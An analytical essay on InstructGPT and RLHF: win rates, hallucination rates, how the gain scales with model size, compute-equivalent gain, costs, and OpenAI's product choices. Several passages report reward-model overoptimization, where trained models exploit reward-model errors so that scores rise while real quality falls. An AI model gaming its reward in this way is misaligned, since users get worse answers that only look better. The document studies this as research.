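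This pattern fits OpenAI's suggestion that the training "unlocks" existing abilities. OpenAI reasoned that the process had little opportunity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. A sentiment test, in which the model labels a snippet from a film review as positive or negative, illustrates how unlocking can work. The untuned 1.3B model was right 59% of the time when given only an instruction, not much better than guessing, and 84% of the time when also given fifteen worked examples. The 1.3B InstructGPT model was right 81% of the time without examples and 84% with them. On this test, human feedback almost completely replaced the examples but gave no further improvement when they were included.

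The evidence from other languages and from code is similar but less clear. More than 96% of the training data was in English and little of it was code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and could answer questions about code. GPT-3 could also do both with careful prompting. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 answered a question about code about half the time and otherwise did something else, such as adding multiple-choice options.

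Unlocking abilities the base model already has may not explain the whole result. InstructGPT still beat the well-prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. The training may have elicited more than a single prefix did, or it may have taught the model something about what labelers regard as a good answer. The difference matters little to a customer, but it affects how far the method can go. If training mainly unlocks existing abilities, the base model limits what it can achieve, and a small model that follows instructions perfectly will still be bad at arithmetic.

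### Results closer to a customer's needs

Labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about individual outputs, which are easier to connect with commercial use than an overall preference. The most useful question was whether the model made up facts. On tasks that require the model to use only what the prompt contains, such as summarizing a document, GPT-3 added other information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time. OpenAI's announcement put InstructGPT's rate at 17% and added a figure of 8% for models with supervised fine-tuning only.

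Halving the rate of invention is a substantial improvement, but a business that summarizes complaints for its staff would still have found something made up in about one summary in five. The 8% makes it hard to credit the whole improvement to RLHF. Shorter outputs may partly explain the 8%, since they leave less room for invention, and the researchers suspected in a separate test that the supervised model's outputs were very short or degenerate. Tasks of this type were only 12% of the test prompts, so a large difference in invention could have only a limited effect on the overall win rate.

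InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to respect an explicit constraint, such as a request for an answer of no more than two paragraphs. About 26% of the prompts in the comparison data contained a constraint. A model needs to follow constraints to be usable inside other software, where an answer of the wrong length or form can break the product. However, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text generating models* reported that InstructGPT struggled with instructions that contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

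Labelers judged 81% of GPT-3's outputs suitable for a customer assistant, compared with 88% for supervised fine-tuning and 90% for InstructGPT. The share of unsuitable outputs therefore fell from 19% with GPT-3 to 10% with InstructGPT. Either error rate would be workable if an employee checked every reply, but not if nobody did. The figures for suitability and invented information pool all three model sizes, so they don't describe any single model a customer could have chosen.

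Some of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the labeling. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. A labeler following that instruction might approve of an answer that a customer who wants directness would consider defective. InstructGPT also went along with false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

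### What customers asked for, and which customers

Before 2022, people usually judged whether a language model was improving by its results on academic tests. Most of these tests cover tasks with answers that a computer can check, mainly classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of the API prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The remainder included chat, rewriting and summarization. So more than half of the prompts had no correct answer, and somebody had to read the output to tell whether it was good.

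InstructGPT's win over the FLAN- and T0-tuned models has some commercial significance. Both of those models were trained on a large amount of instruction-following data, and someone judging by academic standards could well have expected them to do best. On customers' prompts, they did about as well as GPT-3 with the contest-winning prefix, and worse than the model trained only on labelers' demonstrations. The researchers gave two reasons for this: the public datasets concentrate on tasks that are easy to score automatically, and their inputs are less varied than what real users type. InstructGPT's training prompts also came from the same source as the test prompts. That makes the comparison a little unfair as science, but it was a commercial advantage for OpenAI, because it could collect prompts from its customers, which a company without customers cannot do.

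OpenAI described the same conflict between tests and preferences to journalists. According to Kahn, Jan Leike of OpenAI said reviewers and beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses, even though it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks. Kahn concluded that such benchmarks may be a poor proxy for what businesses want. Leike's remark was an early public indication of customers' views, but it came from the seller on launch day and included no figures.

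The percentages for each use deserve less confidence than the preferences. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 from any one user. This is sensible for training a model, but it hides repetition. An application that sends the same instructions thousands of times a day, with a new document at the end each time, would have had almost no effect on the percentages. The 57% therefore reflects the variety of things people tried rather than the amount of text they bought.

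Ouyang and colleagues did not regard OpenAI's customers as representative of the people who might use language models, because for most of the project OpenAI chose API users from a waitlist that began with its own employees and grew through their networks. This probably affects the mix of uses a good deal, because people who join a waitlist to try a new kind of software are more likely to ask it for stories and ideas than an insurance company that needs to sort claims.

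It is less clear that the waitlist exaggerated the preference for InstructGPT. Early users interested in the technology were probably better than the general public at getting good answers from GPT-3. Newcomers would be more likely to type plain requests, where InstructGPT's advantage was greatest, so a wider public might have preferred it by even more. A test on traffic from finished products would have been more informative about paying businesses, but the researchers kept to Playground traffic because it was easier to get users' informed consent there.

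## Testing whether the gain grows with scale

OpenAI's customers would soon be choosing among models larger than GPT-3, so a forecaster also had to ask how the gain from human-feedback training changes as models grow. The gain is a model's advantage over one of the same size without that training. If it stays the same, each new generation gets about the same improvement on top of whatever its size brings. If it grows, size and human feedback together improve a model by more than the sum of their separate effects. A company might also be able to raise the gain at a fixed size by collecting more comparisons or optimizing harder, in which case the company that spent the most on labelers would pull ahead.

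### Survival at 175 billion parameters

In September 2020, whether the gain from human feedback would hold in a model as large as GPT-3 was a guess. The largest summarization model trained with human feedback had 6.7 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 26 times as many. By January 2022, the gain had been measured at GPT-3's size, and only larger models still required extrapolation. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters, and they also preferred it at the two smaller sizes.

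In one 2022 result that points slightly the other way, the larger InstructGPT models did a little worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured this against the 175B supervised model, so InstructGPT may have handled these prompts less well, or the supervised model may have handled them better. They mentioned the dip only for models that had GPT-3's original text mixed into their training. The dip is too small to change a forecast, but it is what one would expect if a large base model already does well on prompts written for it, leaving less for further training to improve.

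### Why a better large model does not show a growing gain

In the summarization experiment, labelers preferred the 6.7B human-feedback model to the Reddit references 70% of the time, and the 1.3B model 61% of the time. Under the preference formula, these rates correspond to reward differences of 0.85 and 0.45, so a fivefold increase in size added about 0.40. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* concludes that human-feedback training "also benefits from scale".

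That is true, but it describes how good the trained models were, not how much human feedback improved them. Larger models usually write better summaries with or without human feedback, and if both groups improve at the same rate, the gain from feedback stays the same. In 2020 the researchers also gave each policy (the model that writes the output) a reward model of its own size, so some of the 0.40 may have come from better scoring by the 6.7B reward model.

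Ouyang and colleagues removed this second problem by using a single 6B reward model for policies of all three sizes, partly to make the effect of policy size easier to see. But they measured every model against the same 175B opponent, and win rates against a strong opponent can misrepresent how the gain changes with size. Suppose, with invented figures, that training lifts a small model's win rate from 5% to 20% and a large model's from 30% to 65%. In percentage points, the gain more than doubles, from 15 to 35. In reward differences, it shrinks slightly, from 1.56 to 1.47, because the same rise in win rate represents a larger reward difference when the win rate is near 0%. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and converting win rates through a common opponent had already overstated the gaps in the FLAN and T0 comparisons. The clean test would compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 directly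 at each size, but the only such result they reported was the 85% win rate for the largest models.

The automatic tests allow a fuller comparison, because scores are available for both InstructGPT and GPT-3 at every size. The table shows InstructGPT's score minus that of a GPT-3 model of the same size, in points out of 100. The prompts contained no worked examples, except on TruthfulQA, whose standard prompt includes six questions with answers.

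| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative answers | +9.2 | +27.8 | +43.8 |
| RTE: does a conclusion follow from a passage? | +1.1 | +4.0 | +10.5 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +22.0 | +28.5 | +0.2 |
| French to English | -4.9 | -4.6 | -4.6 |
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | -6.5 | -11.4 | -4.5 |
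| DROP: counting and arithmetic on a passage | -3.0 | -9.3 | -12.3 |

A reader could pick a row to support almost any view of scaling. On TruthfulQA, the gain grows with model size from 10 to 44 percentage points. GPT-3 scored 19%, 19% and 25%, while InstructGPT scored 29%, 46% and 69%. These automatic scores overstated the benefit of RLHF, but the human evaluations showed a similar pattern, since only the smallest model, at 1.3B parameters, was no better than its GPT-3 counterpart. The gain on RTE also rises, but with only 277 questions, the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

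The sentiment gain disappears at 175B because GPT-3 at that size already followed the bare instruction and scored 90%. The smaller GPT-3 models did little better than guessing, so human-feedback training had a lot to improve. The translation loss is the same at every size, while the DROP loss grows with size. With worked examples in the prompt, the DROP loss was under 2 points at all three sizes, so most of the loss without them probably reflects answer format rather than a growing loss of ability.

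If human-feedback training mainly unlocks abilities that the base model already has, this irregularity makes sense. A larger base model has more abilities to unlock, which increases the gain, but it also does more with a plain request before that training, which reduces the gain. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so a forecaster who knew only that the average win rate was high could not predict whether the gain on open-ended writing would grow or shrink in a model ten times larger.

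### What "100 times the parameters" means

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size, at least on the kinds of tasks their customers had. Their experiment established a lower bound at one model size. The 1.3B InstructGPT model beat a GPT-3 model 135 times as large, so at 1.3B, RLHF helped more than a 135-fold increase in size. Nobody trained a 17.5-trillion-parameter model to measure the effect at 175B, so the result doesn't show that a 175B model with RLHF would match one a hundred times as large without it, or that a company could use RLHF to skip several generations of expensive computing.

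A little algebra shows how unstable the factor is. Suppose that around a given size, each tenfold increase in parameters raises an untuned model's reward by s, and human-feedback training raises it by g. The training is then worth a factor of

m = 10^(g/s)

in parameters. With g = 1.2 and s = 0.5, m is about 250. If g is only 0.8 in larger models, m drops to 40. If g stays at 1.2 but untuned models improve half as fast with size, m jumps to about 63,000, although the training has become no more useful. Because the ratio sits in an exponent, modest errors in either number change the answer by orders of magnitude.

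In an automatic test of sentiment classification, the 6B InstructGPT model scored 90.1% and the 175B GPT-3 scored 89.8%, so the training let a model match an untuned one about 29 times its size. If the same ratio held at 175B, the InstructGPT model of that size would match an untuned model with about 5 trillion parameters. It scored 90.0%, about the same as the 175B GPT-3 and the 6B InstructGPT model.

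On TruthfulQA, the error runs in the opposite direction. GPT-3's score rose by 5.8 points as the model grew 135-fold, or about 0.8 points per doubling. At that rate, matching the 175B InstructGPT model's score would take another 53 doublings, or a model roughly 10 quadrillion times as large. The figure is absurdly large because adding parameters barely helped on this test, so anything that does help will look like an enormous increase in size. We can therefore learn almost nothing about InstructGPT from this figure.

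*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of comparison precise by defining a technique's *compute-equivalent gain*. If the technique improves a model trained with an amount of computation C, and an unimproved model would need computation C' to perform equally well, the gain is C'/C. Both models must make the best use of their computation, so that C' is the minimum needed. When the data don't allow an exact estimate, a lower bound is often enough. If the improved model outperforms a bigger unimproved one, the gain is at least the bigger model's training compute divided by the improved model's.

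Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so a 135-fold difference in their parameters is also a 135-fold difference in compute. A model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need 100 times the compute to train on the same amount of text, but 10,000 times if it also trained on 100 times as much. "Worth 100 times the parameters" is therefore ambiguous unless we know how the hypothetical larger model would be trained.

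Davidson and colleagues estimated InstructGPT's gain at more than 3,900 for instruction following and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and found no gain on many. The 130 is close to the size ratio of about 135 between the largest and smallest models that Ouyang and colleagues tested. The 3,900 is about 29 times what OpenAI's headline comparison supports by itself, so it must depend on some further comparison or extrapolation, and a forecaster would do better to quote the 135. Davidson and colleagues warned that they had little confidence in individual estimates. They also calculated each gain at the scale of the original experiment and said it was unclear how such gains change as training compute increases, which someone extrapolating to larger models would need to know.

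In their survey, putting solved examples in GPT-3's prompt gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 on one collection of language tests and about 2 on two others. If the gain from adding a few examples varies this much between tests, a single number for something as broad as instruction following deserves little trust.

### More comparisons, or a larger reward model

The best early evidence on the value of more feedback came from the summarization project, which trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

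The gain from each doubling of the data is steady, but each doubling costs more than the last. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, raises accuracy by about 3.3 points. Another 3.3 points would require about half a million comparisons in total. Enlarging the reward model gives the same improvement in less than two doublings of its size, without more labelers. The slope for size predicts that a 6.7B reward model should be about 4.3 points more accurate than a 1.3B one. On news summaries, which neither had trained on, the two models agreed with labelers 66.5% and 62.4% of the time, a difference of 4.1 points.

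How long such a line can continue depends on how much labelers agree. Two labelers agreed on 66.9% of the news comparisons, so the 6.7B reward model was almost as accurate as a human judge. A reward model can be more accurate than a single labeler because it can learn what most labelers prefer, while any one labeler sometimes departs from the majority. If all the comparisons were equally hard, each labeler would side with the majority 79% of the time, and a perfect reward model would be right just as often. If instead labelers all agreed on a third of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, no model could do better than 67%. The most the reward model could have improved was therefore somewhere between 0 and 12 points. Extending the slope from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion would add 8.5 points, which may or may not have been possible.

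Size mattered less when a supervised model was used as a judge, choosing whichever of two summaries it assigned the higher probability. On pairs of summaries written by the human-feedback model, its choices agreed with labelers' no more than half the time, and a larger supervised model was not reliably better. The reward models agreed with labelers 62% of the time on similar comparisons. In 2020 this was a good reason to think that human comparisons supplied information a company couldn't get just by training a larger supervised model.

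A more accurate reward model is only useful if the policy trained on it improves, and here the 2022 evidence was discouraging. Ouyang and colleagues found that 175B reward models predicted labelers' choices better, but training them was unstable, and using one would have made reinforcement learning require far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models led to policies that were just as strong. OpenAI could apparently train its largest model with a small reward model, which made the method more practical. But enlarging the reward model along with everything else, an obvious way to get more out of the method, had not worked yet.

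Demonstrations gave a more encouraging result. In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web, on about 6,200 examples of people doing so. According to Davidson and colleagues, using eight times as many examples improved the model more than increasing its size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. An outsider could have known this before InstructGPT appeared. But the result covers only one task, and the starting dataset was tiny, so another eightfold increase might have improved the model much less.

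When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's public language tasks, its reward-model score on customers' prompts stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. The supervised model that beat it had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, so the content of the examples mattered more than their number.

### Optimizing harder

Of the factors OpenAI could have increased, the amount of optimization against the reward model had the clearest limit, which the 2020 paper had already shown. The researchers trained several summarization models against an early reward model, varying the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization they eventually got worse, even though the reward model predicted that they were still improving.

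An invented example shows why. Suppose that drifting a distance d from the starting model improves the real quality of outputs by 2d, but that the policy also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, at a cost of 0.5d². Quality is then

2d - 0.5d²

which peaks at a gain of 2 when d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4. Optimizing harder past the peak destroys what the earlier training achieved. Halving the cost of the mistakes, to 0.25d², moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles the best possible gain. A company with a better reward model can therefore use more optimization, but more optimization is no substitute for a better reward model.

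The same problem affects any imperfect measure of quality. When the 2020 team optimized for ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries by the supervised models, but no more often than chance on summaries by the human-feedback model. A measure that can separate bad outputs from mediocre ones may be useless for separating good from very good, the range in which a company selling a mature product has to compete.

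InstructGPT had a similar optimum. Ouyang and colleagues varied β, the strength of the drift penalty, and labelers rated the outputs best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly when it was 0 or 2. The researchers also doubled the length of reinforcement learning for the 1.3B model. With pretraining text mixed in, the model scored above GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP early in training, but slightly below it by the end.

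In supervised fine-tuning, the models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by the usual test of how well they predicted answers they hadn't seen. Yet labelers' ratings continued to improve with further passes, and the researchers settled on 16. Stopping when overfitting began would have ended training far too early. In reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't show when training has gone too far, so in both cases the researchers needed human ratings to decide when to stop.

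By October 2022, outsiders could also read *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. According to *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), that study used a synthetic setting and confirmed that optimizing too hard for a proxy of the true objective can make true performance worse. A forecaster in late 2022 therefore had good reason to expect progress from repeated rounds of fresh comparisons, which correct the reward model where the policy has learned to exploit its errors, and little reason to expect it from longer training on old comparisons.

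### What later and larger experiments found

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came closest to testing the extrapolation directly. They trained more than 20 models, with policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32B reward model, reinforcement learning raised the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and science by 4.4% for the 9B policy and 1.9% for the 200B policy. The gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model, so the small reward model does not fully explain the larger policy's smaller gain.

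This is good evidence that the gain doesn't have to grow with scale, but the experiment differs from InstructGPT's because the tests have right answers and the reward model learned partly from whether answers were correct. The larger policy presumably started with higher scores and had fewer mistakes to correct, like the 175B GPT-3 in sentiment classification. Test scores could improve less even if labelers preferred the trained model just as strongly as before.

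The results were no more favourable to scaling when Hou and colleagues tested something nearer to human preference. They removed the reasoning questions from AlignBench, a test of general responses, and found that policies trained with a 9B reward model did better than those trained with a 32B one. They suspected that the larger reward model had learned the noise in people's judgements. The larger one did help on tests with definite answers, though not by much. A 9B policy averaged 50.7% across five tests after supervised fine-tuning, 52.3% after reinforcement learning with the 9B reward model, and 53.5% with the 32B one. The 2020 slope for reward-model size was probably real, but much of the improvement in the reward model did not carry over to the model that customers would use.

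They also tried more than 200,000 training prompts. Performance rose quickly at first and then nearly stopped improving, while the reward kept rising. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with far more data at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They added about five million new prompts to an existing million and got no improvement. Test scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

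The ByteDance team then looked at how their reward model had scored the model's answers to the new prompts. On about 90% of prompts, it rated the answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be at least as good as anything the model could produce. When people read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references and contained patterns that merely raised the score. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts did improve the final model, but keeping 20% or 50% made it worse again. This is the same rise and fall as in the summarization experiment, five years later and in models of up to 150 billion parameters.

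Whether and when scores declined depended on the source of the reward. On tasks that a program could check, such as by running the model's code, scores improved throughout training. When the reward model had a known correct answer for comparison, they improved for about 2,800 steps. When it relied only on learned preferences, as with creative writing, they began to fall after about 2,100 steps. The earlier decline is a problem for open-ended requests, which made up more than half of the prompts from OpenAI's customers in 2022.

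Shen and colleagues reported one gain that did hold up in a larger model. Their improved recipe, which selected prompts and trained on mathematics and code first, beat their old one by 1.1 points on their first test set for both a 25B model and a 150B model. On a harder set, it won by 1.2 and 1.4 points, respectively. But both recipes include RLHF, so the comparison shows that an improvement to RLHF carried over to a model six times as large, not how much RLHF itself added at either size. Another of their results gives some idea of that. They found RLHF to be only about as good as having the supervised model write five answers and letting the reward model choose the best. That is useful to a company that doesn't want to pay for five answers every time, but it is worth far less than a hundredfold increase in model size.

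A Harvard experiment suggests why size alone may not increase the gain. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B and a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. The 4B model was better before and after, but it gained no more than the 1B model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's original training increased its gain substantially. The experiment used no human judgements and both models are tiny by current standards, so it is indirect evidence about chatbots. Still, the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning draws on what the base model has learned, and that a bigger model trained on the same text doesn't necessarily have more relevant material to draw on.

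Hou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not scale well when it depended on a learned reward model, the kind OpenAI tested in 2020 and 2022. This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning in general stopped producing gains. They began their study because OpenAI had shown with its o1 model in 2024 that more reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, using methods it had not disclosed.

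A forecaster in 2022 could have allowed for a shrinking gain without knowing any of these later results. The 85% win rate at 175 billion parameters corresponds to a reward difference of 1.73. Hou and colleagues' test scores fell from 4.4 to 1.9 over a 22-fold increase in size. If the reward difference shrank in the same proportion, it would be 0.75 in a model of nearly 4 trillion parameters, and labelers would still prefer the trained version 68% of the time. This is only a stress test, because test scores and reward differences are different quantities.

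## Counting the cost and finding which step produced the gain

A gain that shrinks in larger models can still be worth having if it costs little, and InstructGPT's training used very little computing compared with GPT-3's. The costs are also relevant to judging how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the supervised step before it, which the headline win rates don't show.

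### Cheap computing, more expensive labor

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation they used in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. The table lists the computation and the number of training prompts for each step. The entry for the reward model is an estimate based on its size and the length of the prompts.

| Step, for the 175B model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training | Training prompts | Work for labelers |
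|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% | 12,725 | Writing answers |
| 6B reward model | Well under 1 | Almost nothing | 33,207 | Ranking 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% | 31,144 | None |
| Original GPT-3 training | 3,640 | 100% | | |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two steps with published compute figures, took a total of 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Reinforcement learning took twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning but needed no new labels.

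The 1.8% covers the computing for one final run of each step and no wages. Ouyang and colleagues said that the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but didn't say what fraction. An example with invented prices suggests that labor cost more than computing. If the computing for GPT-3 cost $5 million, 1.8% of that is $90,000. The training and validation sets together held about 14,000 demonstrations and 51,000 rankings. At 15 minutes each and $30 an hour, those would cost about $490,000, more than five times as much as the computing. The count of demonstrations is somewhat too high, because the researchers built several training examples from a single labeler-written instruction. But the total also leaves out the researchers' salaries and the pay of the labelers who judged the finished models. The expense evidently mattered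 to OpenAI, which had only one labeler judge most comparisons "for cost reasons".

On these assumptions, the whole project cost about 12% as much as the computing for GPT-3. That is still cheap, but a forecaster who took "less than 2%" as the full cost would have underestimated it.

The 2020 summarization project seems to have used more resources relative to pretraining. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days, and the training data took thousands of labeler hours. If each GPU sustained 30 trillion operations a second, 320 GPU-days is about 10 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining a 6.7B model on 300 billion tokens, as with the other GPT-3 models, takes about 140 petaflop/s-days, so reinforcement learning added roughly 7% to the compute.

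The bigger difference is in how many tasks the money covered. The 2020 labelers made 64,832 comparisons and improved one task, so a company with a second task would have had to pay again. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings cover tasks from brainstorming to chat, and OpenAI could spread their cost over all its customers. The rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from the same ranking overlap and are less useful than separate comparisons. The invented $490,000 comes to about $1,600 for each of the roughly 300 applications OpenAI had counted in March 2021.

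### Why it matters that the model already existed

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a better model would bring a company an extra $3 million a year before the cost of developing it. If human-feedback training costs $600,000, it pays for itself in about ten weeks. A new base model that produces the same improvement for $30 million would take ten years to pay for itself, and it will be obsolete long before then. Counting only the first year's income, human-feedback training is worth trying if it has at least a 20% chance of success, while the new base model isn't worth trying even if success is certain.

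Two experiments with the same win rate can therefore imply very different chances that a company will sell the result. The cheap improvement also leaves the model's size and architecture unchanged, so the model runs on the same machines at about the same cost per token. And the company can repeat the training on its next base model, using much of what it learned from the last one.

The low cost of human-feedback training limits the profit a forecaster should expect from it, because competitors can afford it too. A rival with its own base model could also hire 40 contractors. If several companies make the same improvement, customers get better models, but no company can charge much extra for them. A rival could not easily copy OpenAI's base model or its supply of prompts from real customers. The low cost should therefore have raised forecasts of how widely companies would use human-feedback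 training more than forecasts of OpenAI's revenue.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the moment, putting more money into aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". In computing alone, a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, trained on the same text, would need 364,000 petaflop/s-days, or 5,600 times as much as the two human-feedback steps.

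The restriction to customers' tasks was necessary because a larger base model tends to improve at translation, arithmetic and many other tasks that labelers seldom saw, whereas human-feedback training had made InstructGPT worse at some of them. The choice of training data mattered even on customers' prompts, where the FLAN and T0 datasets had failed.

Their experiment measured what the first 65 petaflop/s-days and the first 33,000 rankings achieved, but advice to increase investment depends on what the next ones would achieve, a limitation they did not mention. The 2020 reward models gained only about one percentage point of accuracy each time the number of comparisons doubled. The first round of human feedback was clearly a bargain, but that doesn't show that a tenth round would be a better use of money than a larger model.

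### What a 1.3B model would have saved

Some readers saw InstructGPT mainly as a way to make models smaller. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an outsider's note written soon after the paper, predicted that it would be "a big deal". The note recommended the result even to people interested only in capabilities, because of "equal performance with ~100x fewer parameters". Performance was not equal on the academic tests, but the potential saving was real.

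A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For a 175B model that is 350 billion operations, and for a 1.3B model 2.6 billion. In March 2021 the API was producing 4.5 billion words a day, or about 6 billion tokens. If a 175B model had produced all of them, it would have needed

6 billion × 350 billion = 2.1 × 10^21 operations a day

or about 24 petaflop/s-days every day. The reinforcement learning run would equal two and a half days of that, and the original training of GPT-3 would equal five months. A 1.3B model could have produced the same text for about 0.2 petaflop/s-days a day. Real serving costs are higher, because the model also has to read the prompts and because machines that wait for customers' requests rarely run at full speed.

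A small model is also easier to install. At two bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, so the model must be split across several of the largest graphics processors. A 1.3B model takes up 2.6 gigabytes and fits easily on one.

OpenAI could realize this saving only if customers accepted the 1.3B InstructGPT model, and they had good reason to prefer the 175B version. The larger model gave better answers, and anyone whose task needed factual knowledge or careful reading would have noticed the difference. If OpenAI had passed the saving on through much lower prices, its revenue per token would have fallen, and it would have needed far more traffic to increase its profit.

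OpenAI sold instruction-following models in several sizes, but neither the paper nor the announcement breaks down use by size. The two instruction-following models it released later in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were both in its largest size, davinci. This hints that most customers weren't looking for a cheap small model, since OpenAI would probably have upgraded the small ones first if they had been.

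Large price cuts came later. In March 2023 OpenAI offered gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. It didn't disclose the model's size, so human feedback may have helped a smaller model replace a larger one, or OpenAI may have found other ways to run its models more cheaply. The price of a later base model suggests that other ways mattered. OpenAI's documentation page *davinci-002* lists a replacement for both davinci and the smaller curie at $2 per million tokens. OpenAI could sell this model at one price to customers of both older models, even though it has no instruction-following training.

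The limited evidence suggests that the value in 2022 came from the largest models giving better answers. A forecaster who predicted from the 1.3B headline result that OpenAI would profit by shrinking its models would have correctly judged the method important, but for the wrong reason.

### How OpenAI trained the models it sold

From January 2022 until the release of text-davinci-003 ten months later, the instruction-following models on OpenAI's API learned by imitating demonstrations and highly rated outputs, not by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's index of models for researchers eventually specified that "highly rated" meant a score of 7 out of 7 from labelers for overall quality.

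The method is easier to run than reinforcement learning. A model writes several outputs, labelers rate them, the researchers throw away everything below top marks, and the model learns to predict the remaining text as it would any other. In theory, reinforcement learning can lead to the same place. If training maximizes reward minus the drift penalty and succeeds completely, it multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward:

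new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a top-rated output earns a reward of 1, any other output earns 0, and the starting model produces top-rated outputs 20% of the time. The trained model then produces them 40% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. Perfect imitation of the top-rated outputs would give 100%.

Imitation and reinforcement learning differ in how much they can learn from. Imitation trains only on outputs rated 7, so it ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5 and drops any prompt too hard to produce a 7. It also requires a labeler to read every candidate. In reinforcement learning, the reward model can score as many new outputs, good and bad, as the researchers have the compute to generate, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

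The supervised method may have benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning. Jan Leike of OpenAI, when asked about the source of the top-rated outputs, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them were trained with RLHF, the models on the API were partly imitating RLHF outputs.

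OpenAI's choice is still informative. It had the InstructGPT models and evidence that labelers liked them, but it sold something else. Whether it preferred the alternative for quality or convenience, for ten months it evidently did not consider reinforcement learning essential to the product.

Reinforcement learning accounts for more of the gain in the InstructGPT paper's own numbers. InstructGPT beat the 175B supervised model 73.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.02, and beat GPT-3 85% of the time, a difference of 1.73. Subtracting the first difference from the second would attribute about 60% of the whole gain to the stage with rankings and reinforcement learning, and 40% to demonstrations.

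That division of credit is shaky because the same subtraction puts GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, although labelers rated the supervised model higher. The contradiction could come from sampling error or from chaining win rates, which tends to mislead. The split also differs on practical measures. When labelers judged whether responses were suitable for a customer assistant, demonstrations accounted for seven of the nine points of improvement over GPT-3.

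A more basic problem is that the supervised model learned only from demonstrations, while InstructGPT also learned from 33,000 rankings. The 73.4% therefore reflects both the extra human judgements and the different algorithm. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* proposed research to separate these effects. Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation of top-rated outputs, using the same labels for both, would separate them, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

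### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

The release of text-davinci-003 in November 2022 let outsiders make something close to that comparison. Within weeks, Scale AI tested it against text-davinci-002, using its own software and, where the test needed human judges, its own workforce. Scale had also supplied human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in showing that the feedback was worth buying.

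The least favorable result for the new model is probably the most reliable, because it didn't depend on judges. Scale asked both models to classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral, with four solved examples in the prompt. text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%. The difference is only 11 reviews and could be due to chance, but the test shows no sign of an improvement.

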